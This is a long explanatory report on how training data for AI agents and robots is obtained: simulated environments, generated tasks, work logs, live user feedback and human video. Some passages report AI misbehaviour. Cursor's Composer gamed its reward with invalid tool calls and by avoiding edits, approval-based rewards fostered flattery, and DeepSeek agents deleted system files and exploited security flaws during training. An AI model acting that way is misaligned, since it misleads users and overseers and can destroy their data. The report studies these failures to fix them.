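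A simulator can be very accurate over one step and still accumulate errors over a whole task. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in two simple text environments. If errors were independent, about 78% of 25-step attempts would be free of them. Models without special training picked the right next state more than 75% of the time, but rarely got above 65% when they had to judge a whole procedure. In a desktop environment, relevant tutorials helped a model predict up to three steps ahead, but its predictions got worse beyond that.

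Small errors can also have large effects. A model-written shop page can match the real one almost word for word but leave out the one product the agent needs. The page would score highly on textual similarity, even though the agent could not complete the task.

Building an accurate simulator also takes data. In the study with the 99% result, about 20,000 recorded attempts were enough for the simple environments, but accuracy was still improving at 70,000 for a web shop and at 160,000 for a set of software tools. A developer who can't access a system may therefore lack the records needed to simulate it well.

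Simulating an environment with a model is cheap to set up, but every step costs money. In EnvScaler's testing, 100 rounds of two model calls cost 77 cents in total, or about 0.4 cents per call. At roughly that price, making 64 attempts at each of EnvScaler's 7,000 tasks, with 15 steps per attempt, would take 6.7 million simulated responses and cost about $26,000. Writing EnvScaler's 191 environments as code cost about $200, and running the code costs little.

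Language models are more useful for playing people, whose behaviour is hard to write as code. In some of EnvScaler's tasks, a model plays a customer who reveals the details gradually, while a program keeps the records. Qwen3-8B scored 37.0 on BFCL when trained to imitate both attempts with a simulated customer and attempts without one, and about 35.6 when trained on only one kind.

### What a generated task costs

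Song and colleagues spent an average of $1.02 on model use for each environment and 6.4 cents for each task. Testing accounted for three quarters of the cost per environment. At those prices, their whole collection cost about $640. The prices for He and colleagues were three to four times as high but still low.

The number of tokens needed to write an environment depends heavily on the kind of environment. Wu and colleagues used 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per accepted environment, including failed versions, and had to write about two environments for each one they kept. ProgramGym's environments for rebuilding software each took about 3,000 times as many tokens.

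These figures mostly cover writing and automatic checks. Prime Intellect's 4,504 tasks also needed at least 90,000 trial attempts to set their difficulty, and more than 1,000 agents worked in parallel for several days to write them. The figures also exclude the time of researchers and of the experts who describe workflows for systems like WorkForge. Inexpensive tasks may also teach an agent little, since many generated command-line tasks are shallow.

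### Can a model write what it does not know?

A model can't write a realistic task about how a hospital's billing software rejects a claim if it has no information about that process. Critics could go further and argue that a model can't learn anything from tasks it wrote itself, because it must already be able to solve them.

A model can write and check tasks that it can't reliably solve. DeepSeek tested models on 50 of its generated tasks. The model that had written them solved 12% on the first attempt and 26% within four attempts, while GPT-5-Thinking solved 62% and 82%. Writing the tasks was easier than solving them because the model could see the whole database, add one condition at a time and adjust its earlier solution at each stage. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to reliably solve tasks that it at first solves only occasionally.

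Some generators produce tasks that don't challenge the model that wrote them. GLM-5.1 solved 79% of the hardest tasks it wrote for Prime Intellect, and it solved half of them at least 98% of the time. Prime Intellect concludes that GLM-5.1 has little left to learn from the collection. Replacing GPT-5-mini with a stronger model would probably lead to harder tasks.

Imitation experiments are weaker evidence, because the student also learns from the teacher model it copies. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 112,686 office tasks across 612 occupations. On the same tasks, switching to a stronger teacher raised the student's rating by 235 Elo points, while better planning and repair of the tasks raised it by 81. Elo ratings come from comparing pairs of results. On the usual scale, a 235-point lead means winning about 79% of comparisons, and an 81-point lead about 61%.

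*EnvHarness* avoids this problem by using the same model to write the changes and attempt the tasks. Its advice improved average results on all five benchmarks, so a model can apparently find and correct some of its own weaknesses without a stronger teacher. It still relied on graders built by people.

The narrower objection, about missing facts, has more support. When Song and colleagues trained a model on the half of their environments least similar to the BFCL test, it did almost as well as one trained on the most similar half. This suggests that practice in made-up software mainly teaches useful general habits, such as looking up a record before changing it, rather than the rules of a particular company's system. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their environments may have unrealistic business rules and lack the delays, network problems and error patterns of real systems. These gaps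 may partly explain why, in He and colleagues' experiments, generated environments stopped helping once they greatly outnumbered real ones.

Outside material can supply some of the missing facts. Folders that WorkForge filled with files from the web contained 5.4 times as many files as folders a model wrote for the same workflows, and averaged 279 kilobytes instead of 21.5. The difference shows how much a model leaves out when it makes up an office's files, though the comparison did not measure what an agent learns from the folders.

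Mixing real and invented files can introduce contradictions. In one WorkFactory example, an invented summary gives a supplier's discount that doesn't match the shipment quantities in the other documents. To find such errors, Zeng and colleagues have an agent attempt each task using only what the final agent would see. Another model then repairs the files, and a reviewer checks that the repair doesn't give away the answer.

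Running real software is an even better way to find facts that the writer didn't know. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* has an agent carry out each stage of a task in a real program before writing it down. The difficulty of every stage comes from a step where the usual method fails in that particular setup, which the agent discovers only by running the commands. The checks should fail if a solution leaves that step out.

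This approach works only where developers can get the software or files. WorkForge has no comparable material for fields whose documents are private or sensitive, and it still depends on experts to describe the work.

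## Logs of real work as training data

A company that records 10,000 employees for a year collects about 10,000 working years of activity. The corrected version of Mechanize's estimate is only 3,700 to 8,700 working years of tasks. Real work is therefore plentiful, and recordings of it contain facts about offices and software that a model can't make up. But an agent can't practise on a recording, so a developer still has to rebuild the software, set a goal and write a grader. Many employers and workers also don't want to share the recordings.

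### What the records hold

A session log records what a person or agent saw, did and got back during real work. If a coding agent repaired the date library, its log would hold the developer's request, each command and its output, each edit, and any corrections the developer made. It might also record whether the edits were still in the code a week later.

Screen recording covers more kinds of work but is harder to interpret. In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which installed recording software on the work computers of its US employees. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. RTÉ reports that it ran across hundreds of websites, including Google, GitHub and Slack. Meta wanted examples of ordinary computer use, such as choosing from a dropdown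 menu. Such a recording can show that someone changed a spreadsheet cell, but usually not why, or whether the new number was right.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse and keyboard recording | Employers | Each step a person took | The goal, and whether the result was good |
| Coding-agent session | AI companies | Request, commands, outputs, edits and corrections | The results of other edits |
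| Request and finished file | Workers and their employers | The goal and a result someone delivered | The steps, and often the source files |
| Application log | Software vendors | Changes to records, and error messages | Work done outside the application |

Industrial companies also hold telemetry, the readings and control settings of their machines. Like the other logs, it records only what happened, so it doesn't show how the plant would have responded to different settings.

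Many of these records belong to companies that don't train leading models. Barber and Denain note that a vendor such as Salesforce or Slack knows the edge cases of its product better than anyone, and that AI companies have started partnering with vendors. For example, Anthropic works with Benchling on biology software, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. The terms are mostly private, but Barber and Denain think the vendors often help build environments or tasks.

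Another option is to buy the records from workers. OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors for files from past and current jobs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarizes a report by Wired. They wanted each document, spreadsheet or code repository together with the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and preferred work that had taken hours or days. Most office files lack this pairing of a goal with a finished example. In its instructions, OpenAI describes the purpose as measuring how well models do such tasks, so some of the material may be used for tests instead of training.

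### One path through the work

Like any fixed dataset, a log records only what happened. If an accountant filed an invoice under travel, the log doesn't show what would have followed if they had filed it under equipment. Finding that out requires the software or a good copy of it.

A developer can train a model to imitate the accountant, including the accountant's mistakes. Reinforcement learning on the log is harder, because the rewards belong to the accountant's choices and not to the model's. The standard correction is to weight each session by how much more likely the model would have been to take the same actions:

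weight = π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/μ(a_T|s_T)

At each step, s is everything seen so far and a is the action in the log. The probability that the model in training would take that action is π, and the probability that the person or agent in the log took it is μ. The software responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so its behaviour cancels out of the weight. Averaged over enough sessions, the reward times the weight gives the reward the model could expect if it did the work itself.

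A session's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the model is 10% more likely than the accountant to take each logged action, the weight is 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50 and about 13,800 after 100. If the ratio is 0.9 at every step, the weight is about 0.00003 after 100 steps. A few sessions can therefore dominate the average.

Most sessions mix high and low ratios, so the damage is usually smaller than these extremes suggest. Suppose the logged person chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the model chooses one of them 55% of the time. The average squared weight is then 1.01 for one step and 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, for 100 steps. Dividing the number of logged sessions by this average gives a rough estimate of how many of the model's own sessions would be as informative as the log.

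| Model's preference | Worth of 1,000 sessions of 10 steps | Of 100 steps | Of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 905 | 370 | Less than 1 |
| 60% to 40% | 676 | 20 | Less than 1 |
| 75% to 25% | 107 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Logs of short jobs can be useful even to a model that works somewhat differently from whoever produced them, but logs of long jobs quickly lose their value. With human logs, the developer also has to estimate the probability that a person would have clicked somewhere else, because nobody knows it. Weighting the logs can't recover the result of an action that nobody in them took.

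PPO and GRPO avoid the huge products by using a separate ratio for each token and limiting its effect. This works only if the model stays close to the version that produced the data, so it doesn't work for most recordings of people.

Chat is an easier case, because a model needs only the conversation so far to write a different reply. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's message, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and criticizes several new replies, so the log supplies only the starting point. An agent usually also needs a working system to respond to its next action.

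### Sessions rebuilt as practice tasks

DeepSeek uses logs to build those systems. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it encouraged employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their normal work and, if they chose, send back the sessions with comments. It then built separate sets of tasks for general office work and for coding.

For office work, DeepSeek examined the tools that appeared in the sessions, including common business applications and specialized internal systems. It then built mock versions that accept the same inputs, return results in the same format and follow the same rules. It also collected cases where the model had failed and recreated the conditions, including the available tools and the user's behavior. A new model can then attempt the same kind of job many times, with a grader scoring its attempts.

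For coding, DeepSeek kept sessions that were very complex or that the model had handled badly, and removed near-duplicates. It added public GitHub repositories with enough stars, a rough measure of popularity. Several agents turn this material into tasks:

1. A planning agent checks that the project can run in a container and that a program can verify the work. It chooses a moment in the session, or a past version of the code, as the starting point. It then designs several possible pieces of work and lists what the tests should check, including existing features that must keep working.
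2. A building agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, tries everything out and removes traces of the solution.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent reads their attempts and looks for broken software, factual errors, tests that don't match the description and ways to cheat.
5. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it, adjusts any tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for another check.

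The inspection resumes whenever DeepSeek uses the task in a new training run, since new attempts may expose faults that earlier ones did not. DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

Session logs have an advantage over bug reports and invented scenarios because they show which jobs people give to agents and where the current model fails. But DeepSeek doesn't say how many sessions it used or compare training with and without them. The gains it credits to data also include gains from public code, so the contribution of the logs is unknown.

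Mocked tools also have some of the same gaps as the logs. If no session includes a refund requested after the deadline, the builder has to guess how the real software would respond. More sessions reduce the guesswork, and the vendor's documentation can help, but rare errors are likely to be the last behavior that builders reproduce accurately.

Logged requests are useful for testing too. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, created its Cursor Bench test from requests by its own engineers and researchers, with solutions prepared by hand. The test also measures whether an agent follows the conventions of the existing code, which ordinary unit tests often miss.

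### Training on users' reactions

A developer can avoid the imitation and the weighting problem by letting the current model work for real users and training it on what happens. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. They think the person giving the instructions is the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate, and live use includes that person.

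In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model in training is nearly the same as the one that produced the data. This keeps the ratios in the importance weight close to 1.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. After this training, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error for these figures. The gains are small, but they were measured on real work, so they matter more to customers than a similar gain on a benchmark.

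Small improvements like these are hard to detect. If 10% of interactions had led to a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% fall would lower the share to about 9.7%. A standard statistical test would need roughly 140,000 interactions with each version to detect that difference reliably. Users also normally react to only one attempt at a request, so the algorithm can't compare eight attempts at the same job the way GRPO does in a container. Jackson and colleagues confirm that the signal is noisy and needs large batches, which favours companies with many users.

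The reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

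Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, so each case of cheating works like a bug report. This is plausible when users notice the failure. But a user who overlooks a bug will keep the edit without complaining, and the model will get the same reward as for correct code.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents the same technique outside Cursor. The training software receives requests, responses and users' decisions to accept or reject the responses, calculates rewards and continuously updates an agent with PPO.

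### The "Era of Experience"

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a much broader case for this kind of training in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human data limit a model to what people already know, while an agent that learns from its own actions can keep producing new data as it improves. The Decoder links the essay to Sutton's earlier "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods using a lot of computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight.

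Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long streams of experience, whereas current training mostly uses short, separate interactions. The agents would act directly in their environment and get rewards based on measured results, relying less on people to judge actions in advance. For a goal such as getting fitter, the reward might combine a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton date the start of the era of experience to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned by interacting with a program that checks formal proofs. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a great deal from its own attempts, but weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because a proof checker gives an exact answer, can run as often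 as the developer likes and harms nobody when an attempt fails.

The essay leaves open how to choose the rewards. It proposes that people set a broad goal and that a learned function selects and combines the measurements that serve it. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how this would work, including which observations should count and what to do when they conflict. For example, an agent running a shop might raise both sales and returns. Someone has to decide how many extra returns are acceptable for each extra sale, and whether that changes after a product recall.

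Many results also arrive late. Users usually react to Composer's work within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between messages. They think the feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished job. It will also be harder to tell which of the agent's many actions led to the result. Some errors, such as those in accounting, may not surface until the next year's audit, which is too late for a training cycle that takes five hours.

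If the reward depends on users' approval, an agent can also learn to flatter them. Cox describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o model contributed to several suicides. Some of the contractors who now rate ChatGPT's replies are training it to flatter less. Rewards based on measured outcomes, which Silver and Sutton prefer, would help where such measurements exist, but conversations about personal problems rarely produce them.

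Live practice is also risky while an agent is bad at a job. Developers accept training tasks that an agent passes only 2% of the time, but at that rate 49 out of 50 real customers would get failed work. DeepSeek's agents have deleted essential system files during training, sometimes the whole file system, and exploited newly disclosed security flaws. Such a deletion ruins one rollout in a container, but on a customer's server it could destroy the business's records. Learning from live work therefore suits refining skills an agent already has, and is a poor way to teach it new ones.

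### Consent, confidentiality and the law

Meta's recording programme met opposition from employees within weeks. They could not opt out on their work laptops. More than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared that it would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. In the week that news of the programme broke, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. In June, it allowed employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, which the petitioners considered inadequate.

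Meta suspended the programme on 22 June because anyone at the company could read some of the recorded data (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). The exposed material included private conversations, performance data and, according to one employee in Quartz (2026), tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so there is no published gain from training to weigh against the dispute.

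Meta couldn't run the programme in Europe. According to Platformer, privacy law and worker protections there prevent such invasive tracking. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for handling personal data and may collect only what its stated purpose requires. Employees' consent is a weak basis because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's request. An employer would also struggle to show that its purpose requires continuously recording everything on a screen.

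The person who uploads past work may not own the information in it. A contractor who sends OpenAI an old spreadsheet could breach a former employer's confidentiality even after deleting the names. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential details and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool to help. Legal experts quoted in the Wired report warned that this relies heavily on each contractor's judgement and that details in code or structured data can be missed. Removing more information lowers the risk, but it can also take out the client's terms or the odd exception that made the job realistic.

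OpenAI's chat reviewers don't see usernames, and the company filters conversations for personal information before reviewers see them. The filter can miss unusual identifiers and indirect references. Reviewers sometimes see a summary of what the user discussed before, including roughly where the user lives. A person who works with the conversations told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

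Companies can also refuse access to agents. Barber and Denain report that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most agents from its site. A developer whose agents are blocked can't learn from live use of the site and has to build a copy or reach an agreement with the owner.

DeepSeek relies on volunteers, which avoids the compulsion that angered Meta's employees, but a partner's customers may appear in a session without having agreed to it. Volunteers probably withhold their most sensitive work. If so, the logs will contain many routine coding and office tasks but much less work from medicine, law and finance, where public files are already scarce.

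## Sensor and action data from robots and vehicles

Physical work leaves even fewer usable records than office work. The largest open collection of recordings of robots doing tasks holds 3,500 hours, about five months of nonstop work. Companies have responded by recording people instead, and the biggest of these collections has passed a million hours. A robot whose model has trained on recordings like these may need only an hour of its own data to learn a simple job. But success tends to rise by a similar amount each time the hours increase tenfold, so each gain requires far more data than the one before.

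### What a robot record holds

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, for example to make a two-armed robot fold a towel. Many times a second, the system saves the camera images, the angle of each joint and the command it sent to each motor. Some robots also record the force on their grippers. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how a model learns from these recordings. The model receives the images and joint positions from one moment and predicts the next action, and training reduces the difference between the predicted action and the person's.

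Action data can be compact. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of two-handed work with 16 numbers. Each hand has three for its position, four for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. At 30 frames per second, an hour contains about 1.7 million numbers.

Web video shows people's actions but doesn't record their exact movements or the forces they apply. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, according to *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), and many of the videos show people handling objects. Software can estimate roughly where a hand moved, but the images don't show how hard it squeezed. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

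Even rough estimates of movement help. Ma and colleagues trained one model only to predict 1,000 hours of first-person video, and another to also predict the hand movements in about half of the footage. Both then learned from the same demonstrations by a simulated robot. When the background changed, the first model succeeded in 13.0% of attempts and the second in 34.8%. The estimates also have to be consistent. Converting four datasets to one system of coordinates raised success on the same test from 43.2% to 52.2%.

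### Ways to collect it

| Route | Main cost | Scale so far | What the record loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | 3,500 hours in the largest open set | Natural speed and touch |
| Hand-held or wearable grippers | A person and a device | Over 500,000 hours at one company | The robot's joint positions and motor commands |
| Cameras worn by people | A camera, or nothing for web footage | Over 1 million hours | Commands, forces and exact hand positions |
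| Robots at work | Little beyond the robot's normal running costs | About 190,000 hours at one company | Variety |

Teleoperation gives the most exact record for a given robot, but it is slow. Robotics Center, a vendor, estimates in its guide *Why Real Robot Data Beats Simulation* that an operator with a virtual-reality headset can record 15 to 25 tabletop demonstrations an hour, for at most three or four hours a day. Operators often can't feel what the robot is holding, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the group behind *Open-HumanWAM*, reports that even a cheap station costs about $20,000.

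The robotics company Generalist collects data on manual tasks without using a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes how its workers wear pincers that record small movements and images as they do the tasks. They can work at close to normal speed, whereas teleoperators have to cope with delays and a poor view. The recordings still have to be translated for a robot whose arms have different joints and limits.

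Head-mounted cameras are even cheaper. Understanding AI reported that in May 2026 the startup Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free so that it could film the work with cameras under the brims of its cleaners' caps and sell the footage to robotics companies. But much of this kind of video is unusable. Ma and colleagues began *Open-HumanWAM* with 104,289 hours of video and kept 50,000 after removing clips with hidden hands, sudden jumps in the estimated positions or long periods of inactivity.

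Robots that already do paid work can record exact commands at little extra cost. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. The drawback is that this data mostly covers package sorting. Deepak Pathak, the head of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that a robot needs a fair amount of data before it is useful enough to collect more this way.

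### The fleet behind a million hours

A robot usually produces about three hours of training data a day, according to the newsletter *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*. Running several shifts can extend this, and Live in the Future assumes 17 hours a day in its estimate of costs at a data centre run by the Chinese robot maker AgiBot.

| Recording time per robot | Hours a year | Robots needed for a million hours a year |
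|---|---|---|
| 3 hours a day, 260 days | 780 | 1,282 |
| 17 hours a day, 260 days | 4,420 | 226 |
| Nonstop | 8,760 | 114 |

Live in the Future assumes wages of $6 an hour in China and $30 in the US. If an operator is paid for eight hours and records three, a million hours would cost about $16 million in Chinese wages or $80 million in American ones. At $20,000 each, the 1,282 robots would add $26 million. These rough figures suggest that a large company could afford a million hours of teleoperation. Collecting varied data would cost more because the robots would have to move between homes and workplaces.

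Published collections are much smaller than such a fleet could produce. DROID, an open dataset, took 50 people a year to collect and contains 350 hours, or seven hours per person. They recorded in 564 scenes, which probably explains some of the slow pace. By contrast, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported in November 2025 that Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, a rate of over half a million hours a year. The company did this mostly by placing thousands of devices in homes, warehouses and workplaces.

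### The largest collections in late 2026

Open X-Embodiment (2023) was the first well-known attempt to pool robot data on a large scale. It combined 60 datasets from 22 types of robot. Its more than one million recorded movements total only about 2,000 to 3,000 hours. Most of the growth in data since then has come from recording people.

| Collection | Hours | What it records | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
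| DROID | 350 | Teleoperated robots | Open |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000–3,000 | Robots of 22 types | Open |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | A fleet of 100 teleoperated robots | Open |
| ABC-130K | 3,500 | Robots doing tasks | Open |
| Physical Intelligence's data for its π0 model | Over 10,000 | The company's robots, of seven types | Private |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Factory workers with head cameras | Open |
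| Generalist's data for GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | People with wearable devices | Private |
| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | People in web video, mostly first-person | Open |
| Dyna Robotics' data for DYNA-2 | Over 1,000,000 | People in first-person video | Private |

Most larger totals for robot data combine the same sources or include simulation. One total of about 35,000 hours draws on Open X-Embodiment, AgiBot World and other sources.

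### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Goldberg compares robot data with the data used to train chatbots by measuring both in time. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data and took just under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. Goldberg therefore disputes forecasts of general-purpose robots within a few years, and wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering so that robots can start useful work and collect data sooner.

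Reading Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens at 300 words a minute without a break would take 143,000 years. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) gives only 20,000 years at the same reading speed, mainly because its calculation implies a corpus of about 2.3 trillion tokens.

The assumption about the rate of collection is out of date, at least if recordings of people count. Generalist collects more than a calendar year of data every week. It has half a million hours of data (57 years) and Dyna has a million (114 years), which reduces the gap from 100,000-fold to between 900-fold and 1,800-fold. If only robots' own movements count, the largest open dataset is still about 250,000 times too small.

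It is much less clear that reading time and robot time measure the same thing. Writing Microsoft's corpus would take nearly eight times as long as reading it, so the gap grows by that factor when the comparison uses the time spent producing each kind of data. The gap narrows when the comparison uses tokens and action numbers, because an hour of reading covers about 24,000 tokens, while an hour of two-handed work contains 1.7 million action numbers, about 70 times as many. However, most of those action numbers barely differ from the ones just before.

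The comparison also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Robot models often start from models trained on web images, text or video, so they don't have to learn what a towel is from robot data. But nobody has shown that a year of folding towels and stacking cups teaches as much about physical work as a year of reading teaches about language. The 100,000-year figure is therefore a useful measure of how little robot data existed in 2025, but it is a poor forecast of when robots will become capable.

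Another estimate, based on what robots should be able to do, comes from AgiBot's Yao Maoqing, who also runs a company that supplies robot data. According to 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, a report for the business news site Wallstreetcn, Yao told a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 that the industry may need about 100 million hours of data before robots can follow open-ended instructions and do common tasks with a basic success rate of 70% to 80%. That is about a ninth of Goldberg's 100,000 years, but Generalist would still need roughly 190 years to collect it at 10,000 hours a week.

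Generalist disputes that there is a shortage. Its announcement of GEN-0, which trained on 270,000 hours of data, has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The announcement also reports that more pretraining data improved results on all 16 sets of tasks tested. This is hard to reconcile with the heading, since a developer with enough data should gain little from adding more. Generalist has shown that it can collect data quickly, but not that it has enough.

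### More hours, or more places and objects?

*Open-HumanWAM* has the most detailed public test of how robot success changes with hours of human video. Ma and colleagues pretrained models on up to 50,000 hours, then trained each model on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. The demonstrations all had the same plain background and lighting. A harder test changed the background, lighting and table height and added clutter.

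| Hours of human video | Success with new backgrounds | Success with everything changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Under the original conditions, success stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the hours. Human video therefore helped the robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings and did almost nothing for tasks it had already practised in the same place. The results fit a simple formula:

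success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 50,000 hours added about 11 points on both tests. Ma and colleagues used bigger batches for the larger datasets, so those runs also used more computation. The extra computation probably explains only part of the gain, because models trained on small datasets had stopped improving with further training, and the comparison used the best version from each run.

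A separate experiment changed both the hours of data and their variety. In one series, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, from 62 tasks in 222 scenes at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes at 5,000. In the other, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that each tenfold increase in hours added about 16 points in tests with new backgrounds when variety grew too, and about 11 when it didn't. Both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the difference comes from the small sets, where 100 varied hours gave a score about eight points higher than 100 narrow ones.

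More hours and more variety both help, and a developer with a fixed number of hours should spread them over more places, much as He and colleagues found with repositories for coding agents. But the experiment can't show how useful it is to keep recording in a handful of places, because nearly 3,000 scenes is already a lot of variety. Generalist also concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is thin. The eight training sets it compared differed by less than 5% in prediction error, and it doesn't state their sizes.

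Tests at larger scales show a similar pattern. Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of human video, followed by some robot data. The average score on 14 tasks was 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, according to Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. Dyna Robotics is now aiming for 10 million hours. If the score keeps rising by an average of 11 points with each tenfold increase in video, it would reach about 64%. Individual tasks can improve more suddenly than the average. The score for turning the key of a lockbox was 0% with up to 100,000 hours and 90% with a million.

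*EgoScale* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, found an almost perfect logarithmic relationship between hours of human video and the error in predicting human hand movements. NVIDIA reports that this error was strongly correlated with performance on real robots. It also reports that pretraining on more than 20,000 hours of video, followed by training on a small amount of matched human and robot data, raised average success by 54%.

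Results on real robots don't always follow such a smooth curve. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) tested a real robot on three tasks, with 20 attempts at each. It compared a series of models that learned from estimated hand movements with a series that learned from *latent actions*, which are codes that a separate model infers from the change between video frames. Latent actions require no hand measurements.

| Hours of human video | Success with estimated hand movements | Success with latent actions |
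|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| 3,000 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 5,000 | 55.0% | 85.0% |

With hand movements, the last 2,000 hours erased the whole improvement. Success on a cup task fell from 100% to 40%. Each average covers only 60 attempts, so chance could explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. NVIDIA's *DreamDojo* (2026) also uses latent actions, because its 44,000 hours of human video have few action labels. Better labels may therefore help as much as more footage.

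### People compared with robots as a source

Human video is cheaper than robot data, and it may also be better for pretraining. In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks outside those demonstrations, the model pretrained on human video predicted the robot's actions with an error of 0.0204, compared with 0.0254 for the model pretrained on robot data. Increasing the robot pretraining data from 100 to 5,000 hours barely changed the error on these tasks.

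In a separate comparison in the paper, on a real robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 90% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, against 0% for a model with neither kind of pretraining. That test didn't include the model pretrained on robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* later compared the two sources on complete tasks, though only in simulation. With 5,000 hours of data, human video gave 52.3% success with new backgrounds and robot data gave 45.6%. With 100 hours, robot data were slightly better.

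An hour of human data contains more experience than an hour of robot data. The 100-hour human set in *HumanScale* had about 45,000 separate movements and the robot set only 8,000, because teleoperated robots move slowly and often stand idle. People also work in more varied places. A robot dataset with as many scenes and movements might work just as well, but it would be very expensive to collect.

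Robot data are still needed for the last step, but in much smaller amounts. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and five robot demonstrations per task did better with new backgrounds than a model trained on 50 demonstrations per task without the video. Generalist's *GEN-1* (April 2026) reports an average success rate of 99% with about an hour of robot data per task, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. GEN-1 also had better algorithms and practice on the tasks, so the extra human data explain only some of the gain. Four months later, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 59% success on ten short tasks after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after training on five minutes of demonstrations per task.

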